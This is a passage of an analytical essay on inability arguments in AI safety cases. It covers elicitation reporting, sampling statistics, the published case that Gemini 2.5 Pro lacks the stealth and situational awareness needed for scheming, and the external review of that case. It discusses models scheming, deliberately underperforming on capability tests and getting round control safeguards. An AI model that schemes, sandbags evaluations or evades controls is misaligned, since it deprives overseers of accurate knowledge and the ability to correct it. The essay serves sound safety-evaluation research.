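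- every attempt, including pilots and abandoned prompts, scaffolds and models, and how many succeeded
- the stopping rule, since someone who stops only at the first success will eventually report one for almost any model
- which attempts they excluded and why, as Epoch did when infrastructure failures cut off some of Astra's extra attempts
- the budget for each attempt and the total spent, in money, time and computation
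- what people contributed, including who wrote the prompts and whether they knew the answers
- who judged the outputs, what the judges knew, and how they settled disagreements

Anyone who cites a single striking output, whether a success or a failure, can usually supply most of this in a paragraph. Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to report, because a transcript of a near success could help an attacker. The protocol by Carro and colleagues allows evaluators to share a registration only with a secure third party or review board. Evaluators could do the same with transcripts and still publish the number of attempts, the budget and the stopping rule.

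## Using an inability claim in a safety decision

If a model seems unable to cause a particular harm, its developer may conclude that releasing it is safe with respect to that harm. This is an inability argument, and the model's failures in a test are only one step in it.

### From failed tests to a safe release

The fullest account of these steps is by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Railways and nuclear plants have used them for years. For an inability argument about AI, the developer has to show that:

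1. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, has listed ways in which users or the AI system itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes chosen so that a system that fails them couldn't carry out anything on the list.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning on demonstrations of how to do them.
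4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability to do these tasks if the system has it.
5. The system will remain unable to do them throughout the deployment window, the period that the argument covers.
6. The red team is about as good at finding ways to cause harm as the people and AI systems it stands in for.

Only the third step is a test result. The second depends on choosing proxy tasks that test knowledge or skills an attacker would need. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) rightly explains that it uses multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry because the knowledge they test is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. A low score is therefore reassuring, even though a high score doesn't prove danger. If a proxy task is harder than the real one, or needs some unrelated skill, a model could fail it and still be dangerous.

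The fourth step can fail if there are too few demonstrations, or if they show a different method from the one the system would use. Password-locked models are one way to check this. The fifth step can fail if the system keeps learning from its users, or if someone downloads and retrains it. Clymer and colleagues expect the sixth to be hard to justify, because a red team will never find the best scaffold for every task. They suggest either leaving a margin of safety or watching for better scaffolds after release. Watching for them helps only if the developer can still withdraw the model.

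Suppose the five steps other than the test result each have a 95% chance of being true, independently of one another. The chance that at least one is false is then 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% over the deployment window as an example of an acceptable risk of catastrophe. A false step doesn't by itself cause a catastrophe, but to keep the total risk below 0.1%, fewer than about 1 in 226 cases with a false step could lead to one. The inability argument can't establish that, so the developer needs either much more confidence in each step or some other protection.

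### Where sampling and search enter the argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues set out an inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). Several of them were at the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The template starts with the easiest ways to cause unacceptable harm, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. In their example, someone with technical training but no security expertise wants to attack critical infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model wouldn't raise this person's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice.

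| Step | What the developer has to show | What it settles in the inability claim |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models | The list includes the easiest ways to cause unacceptable harm | Whose methods and resources the test must match |
| Proxy tasks | Failure on them means that the attacker gains too little to matter | The tasks and the threshold p₀ |
| Test setup | The setup resembles how an attacker would use the model | Tools and human help |
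| Result | The model scored below the threshold, and no error in the test explains this | The number of samples |
| Elicitation | Neither careless testing nor deliberate underperformance explains the failures | The permitted methods, E, and how hard to search them |

How hard testers should search for a way to get the model to perform the task depends on the attacker's skill. For an unskilled attacker, Goemans and colleagues think limited elicitation may be enough. For the most skilled, they want testers to try prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning until no spurious failures remain and further work brings little improvement, which is close to METR's procedure. They also want an independent reviewer to see the transcripts.

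The template is much less specific about sampling, so the developer has to add the number of attempts, which can affect the result a good deal. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) counts a cybersecurity challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. On its main set of challenges, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 30 to 50 attempts at each and the other models had 10 to 30. A model with a 3% chance of success per attempt solves a challenge 70% of the time with 40 attempts but 46% with 20. Giving the newest model more attempts is sensible in a safety test because it makes a hidden ability easier to find, but some of that model's lead over the older ones may come from the extra attempts.

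Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail. Attackers may keep their best methods secret, a state may have better training data than the testers, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to choose tasks the model fails. They recommend setting the thresholds low enough to allow for such surprises. Their template treats each claim as either true or false, but they suggest that later versions should attach probabilities.

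### Stealth and situational awareness in Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind published an inability argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Mary Phuong and colleagues argued that the model, when used inside the company, was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. They argued that to cause such harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of a very skilled human and at least basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about its own circumstances. They concluded from their evaluations that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

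Google tested the two abilities separately, with 50 attempts at each test and a scaffold that let the model reason and reflect.

| | Situational awareness | Stealth |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 11 | 5 |
| Solved, by Google's criteria | 2 | 2 |
| Weakest results | No success in 50 attempts on 8 tests | Low success rates on 3 tests |
| Best results | 42% | About 44% and 35%, similar to people |

If a model fails a test 50 times in a row, the 95% upper limit on its success probability is about 6%. A model with a 1% chance of success on one of the eight tests would still fail all 50 attempts 61% of the time. This would be poor reassurance about a hacking tool, because an attacker can discard the failures and try again. A scheming model can't retry as freely, because a failed attempt may expose it. At a success rate of 5%, there are on average 19 failures for each success, so a low rate is fairly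 reassuring, but only if someone is likely to notice the failures.

Requiring two abilities also makes the argument look stronger than it may be. Suppose each finding that the model lacked an ability had a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance of both findings being wrong would be 1%. But the same company tested both abilities on the same model with similar scaffolds, so poor elicitation could have hidden both, and the chance of both findings being wrong could be as high as 10%.

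### What the external review found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) describes a review of this argument by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counteract the developer's natural bias towards its own case. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and releasing the tests, but found important gaps.

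Several of these were in the wording. The headline claim covered any severe harm from a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its developers' intentions), while the argument covered only scheming. Google DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm or specified whether "internal deployment" meant its own staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the claim applied to the model alone or with tools and long-term memory. People often leave these details out of inability claims.

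The reviewers also disputed the premise that harm requires great stealth. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe damage. The reviewers replied with two accidents in which nobody was hiding anything. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and faulty trading software cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. The reviewers define severe harm as at least $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths, so only the CrowdStrike crash qualifies. It shows that people under ordinary oversight can cause severe harm. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because an accident doesn't show that someone could cause the same damage on purpose without being skilled at hiding it.

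The reviewers' criticism of the tests is the most useful part of their review. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests require the model to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers estimate that there are really about three distinct tests. A model could also fail them because it lacks persistence or skill with tools, or because the tests are too short for it to learn about its circumstances gradually. Of the five stealth tests, the reviewers think that only two meaningfully support the claim and that two others, including the one with the 44% success rate, count weakly against it.

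They concluded that the results are moderately good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably do what these tests measure, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use. More attempts at the same 11 tests wouldn't have helped much, because they would still have covered only a narrow set of tasks.

The reviewers also objected that Google DeepMind hadn't ruled out deliberate underperformance, since a model with even modest strategic awareness would have a reason to fail tests designed to detect that awareness. This is a fair criticism of relying on the scores alone, but it would apply to almost any result. It becomes testable only when someone specifies a method that should reveal a hidden ability, as researchers who study password-locked models do.

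The reviewers' strictest standard comes from other industries, where the acceptable chance of a catastrophic failure is often around one in a billion. They argue that nobody can show a system meets this standard by testing it from the outside. By the 3/n rule, that would take about three billion attempts without a failure. But Google DeepMind had claimed "almost certainly", a far weaker standard, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the argument to decide on deployment or had meant it as research.

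The two sides had little exchange. Google DeepMind clarified the headline claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, and the reviewers describe their work as only a first response to a published argument. The original paper had already acknowledged several of the reviewers' points. It listed better scaffolds, deliberate underperformance, noisy human baselines and tests that might be too specific among the ways its argument could fail, but stated that the argument would hold in the near future. The reviewers object that it didn't estimate how likely these problems were or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

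### "No evidence that it can" and "we cannot rule out that it can"

Both statements can be true of the same test. Suppose a model is dangerous if its success probability is above 1%, and a tester can use one fixed prompt.

| Successes | 95% lower limit | 95% upper limit | Is there good evidence that it can? | Can the tester rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0 | 5.8% | No | No |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% | No | Yes, for this prompt |
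| 8 of 1,000 | 0.4% | 1.4% | No | No |
| 20 of 1,000 | 1.3% | 2.9% | Yes | No |

(Each limit is one-sided.) Two companies can agree about what 50 failed attempts show and still disagree about releasing the model, because they place the burden of proof differently. A company that treats models as safe until proven dangerous will release it, and a company that requires proof of safety won't.

Which side should have the burden depends on the costs. If q is the probability that the model has the ability, H the expected cost of releasing such a model without safeguards, and C the cost of the safeguards, then the safeguards are worth having when

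q × H > C, or q > C/H.

If the harm would cost 1,000 times as much as the safeguards, a 0.1% chance that the model has the ability is enough to justify them. A good search can fail to find the ability and still leave a much higher chance than 0.1% that the model has it. For severe harms, a lack of evidence that the model has the ability is therefore usually a poor reason to leave out cheap safeguards.

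Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels" (CCLs), at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. If the evidence can't rule out that a model has reached one, the company labels it "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds safeguards. It did this in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, for the level concerning help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After further analysis, the company concluded that the model hadn't reached that level.

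On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the level in its framework at which a model can attack well-defended systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, which indicated significant advances in programming and cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

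Less than four weeks later, on 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. This meant that with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026). If its rules had required proof of the ability before any precautions, the company would not have had to act until much later.

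Anthropic came to the opposite kind of verdict that month, finding that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached the company's CB-2 threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a finding that the model lacks the ability, which is a stronger claim than having no evidence that it has the ability. The finding is only as reliable as Anthropic's tests were likely to reveal the ability if the model had it.

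### Why a null result isn't a finding of inability

The best-known experiment on whether AI helps beginners with biology lab work is a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Some participants could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. On the main measure, 5.2% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. This result does not prove that AI is no help to beginners.

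But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial was unlikely to detect a benefit. With about 75 people per group, it had at most about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference if AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. It would have needed more than 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling.

Hong and colleagues got more information by combining results from the individual tasks, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have made people about a quarter less successful, or more than two and a half times as successful. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the trial did not prove a benefit, but it also includes effects that a regulator would want to know about.

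The uncertainty grows when someone has to complete several tasks. If a project consisted of three such tasks in a row, and AI multiplied the chance of success on each by the same factor, the overall factor would be 1.4³, or about 2.7. At the ends of the interval it would be 0.4 and 18. (This assumes that the tasks are hard enough for success rates to rise that much.)

The trial could have supported an inability claim only if it had ruled out any benefit large enough to matter. If a regulator had decided beforehand to accept at most a 1.5-fold improvement per task, the upper end of the interval would have had to be below 1.5. A trial with many more participants might have achieved that, but its result would still have applied only to beginners using those models in the time they had.

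A trial with people takes months, and developers release new models in the meantime, so the age of the models tested is a serious limit. Google DeepMind cited preliminary results from such a trial in its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, although the participants had used the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. It called the results a useful signal about how information from AI translates into practical work, which seems right, but they can't show that the newer model is unable to help.

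### Margins, expiry dates and retesting

A margin of safety is the gap between what a model can do and what would be dangerous. Developers can measure it by giving the model easier versions of the dangerous task. If the model can do only the simplest versions, small improvements in prompting are unlikely to make it dangerous, but if it nearly succeeds at the hardest, they may. Developers can't tell which is the case from fifty failures on a single very difficult task.

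Google's cyber tests show how quickly a margin can shrink. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of 12 challenges at the level of an experienced professional, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them about half a year later. By then the old challenges could no longer support a claim of inability. Google DeepMind had also prepared a second version with 13 challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish. The company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level but had passed the alert threshold, which is set lower to give early warning.

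Replacing tests that have become too easy is reasonable, but a developer who could do this indefinitely would always have a test that the model fails. The developer therefore needs to explain why an attacker would have to be able to do the new tasks, preferably in writing before anyone knows the scores.

Changing the threshold can have a similar effect. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for chemical and biological risks, but Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach the revised one, even though it did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions. The revised framework may well be better calibrated to real-world harm, as Google DeepMind says, but the two assessments don't show that Gemini 3 Pro is less capable.

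How long an inability claim lasts depends on whether it covers one fixed model or its successors too. Suppose that a developer's models can do tasks that take a person up to two hours, and that the dangerous task takes 16 hours. The margin is a factor of eight, or three doublings. If the length of task that new models can do doubles every four months, the claim about successors expires after about a year. In general, its lifetime is

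(log₂ M − e) × d,

where M is the margin, e is the number of doublings that outsiders could gain through better elicitation, and d is the doubling time. If a better scaffold is worth one doubling, the claim about successors lasts eight months. The claim about the original model loses one doubling to the scaffold but doesn't expire merely because the company trains a new one.

Google DeepMind's argument about scheming applied for four months to immediate successors of the tested models. Barrett and colleagues objected that this time limit was not based on anything measurable, and that the company was working to improve some of the same abilities during that period because customers want models that plan well and understand their surroundings. They recommend retesting when the model or its deployment changes, when routine tests show a jump in ability, or when new information about threats appears.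 For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a natural trigger for retesting would have been the first success on any of the eight tests that it had failed 50 times.

Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the 11 situational awareness tests, one more than its predecessor, and one of four stealth tests. Google DeepMind again found that the model had not reached the critical level, but called this part of its assessment exploratory and set no explicit standard for acceptable risk. Without such a standard, it is hard to know how many more tests a model would have to pass before the company concluded that it had reached that level.

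Retesting is useful only if someone can act on the result. The template by Goemans and colleagues includes a procedure for revising the argument when the threats change and another for taking the model offline in an emergency. They concede that a company would have strong incentives not to take its model offline. If people can download the model, withdrawing it has little effect, so the original argument has to allow for years of improvements in scaffolds and fine-tuning.

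### What the rules require

The main public standard for elicitation is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises the risk that testers miss an ability or that the model deceives them. The elicitation must also match what realistic attackers could do and the tools the model will have once deployed. Developers must leave a safety margin for poor elicitation and for later improvements in the model.

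These requirements cover most of what an inability claim needs, but they set a standard of effort without specifying how many samples to take. A developer could meet them with 50 attempts or 5,000, although 5,000 would support a claim about a hundred times stronger. State-of-the-art elicitation also improves, so a test that met the standard one year may not meet it the next.

Company frameworks leave more to judgement. Google's requires a full set of early-warning tests before the first public release of a new frontier model, and more tests if a later version has meaningful new abilities. Its decisions must leave a margin for the limits of the tests and of the company's understanding of the threats. OpenAI's framework, according to Axios, required the company to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. In each case, the company that wants to release the model also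 judges whether its own search was good enough, so outside reviewers need the budgets and transcripts as well as the conclusion.

### Can these arguments still work for the strongest models?

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues described inability as the simplest and best understood reason to think a system safe, and noted that developers largely relied on it. Clymer and colleagues expected this to change. They rated tests of dangerous abilities as potentially strong evidence but "weak" in scalability, because a system able to automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. Astra supports their view on cyberattacks, since its developer has just announced that the model has this ability and so can't cite inability as a reason to think it safe.

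Barrett and colleagues think that testing a model from the outside can't by itself justify a decision on which many lives depend, even if the model fails every test. They also want evidence about how the company manages changes to the model, protects its testing software and responds to commercial pressure. This evidence would reveal some errors that no amount of sampling could, but it wouldn't replace the tests, since a well-run company can still release a dangerous model if it doesn't know what the model can do.

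One reason to keep using inability arguments is that a model can be very strong in one field and far from dangerous in another. Google DeepMind and Anthropic still make separate findings for separate harms, and reaching a cyber threshold should not invalidate a well-supported finding about another harm. An inability argument can also be convincing without a perfect search for ways to draw out the capability, if the model falls far short of the dangerous level. For example, hardly anyone thinks a better prompt would enable GPT-2 to cause a catastrophe.

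Developers who stop claiming that a model is completely unable to cause harm often turn to control arguments, which hold that it can't cause harm while particular safeguards are in place. These are also inability arguments, with the safeguards added to the conditions. Clymer and colleagues use the same steps for both. A red team looks for ways around the safeguards, fails to find any, and argues that it searched about as well as a real attacker would.
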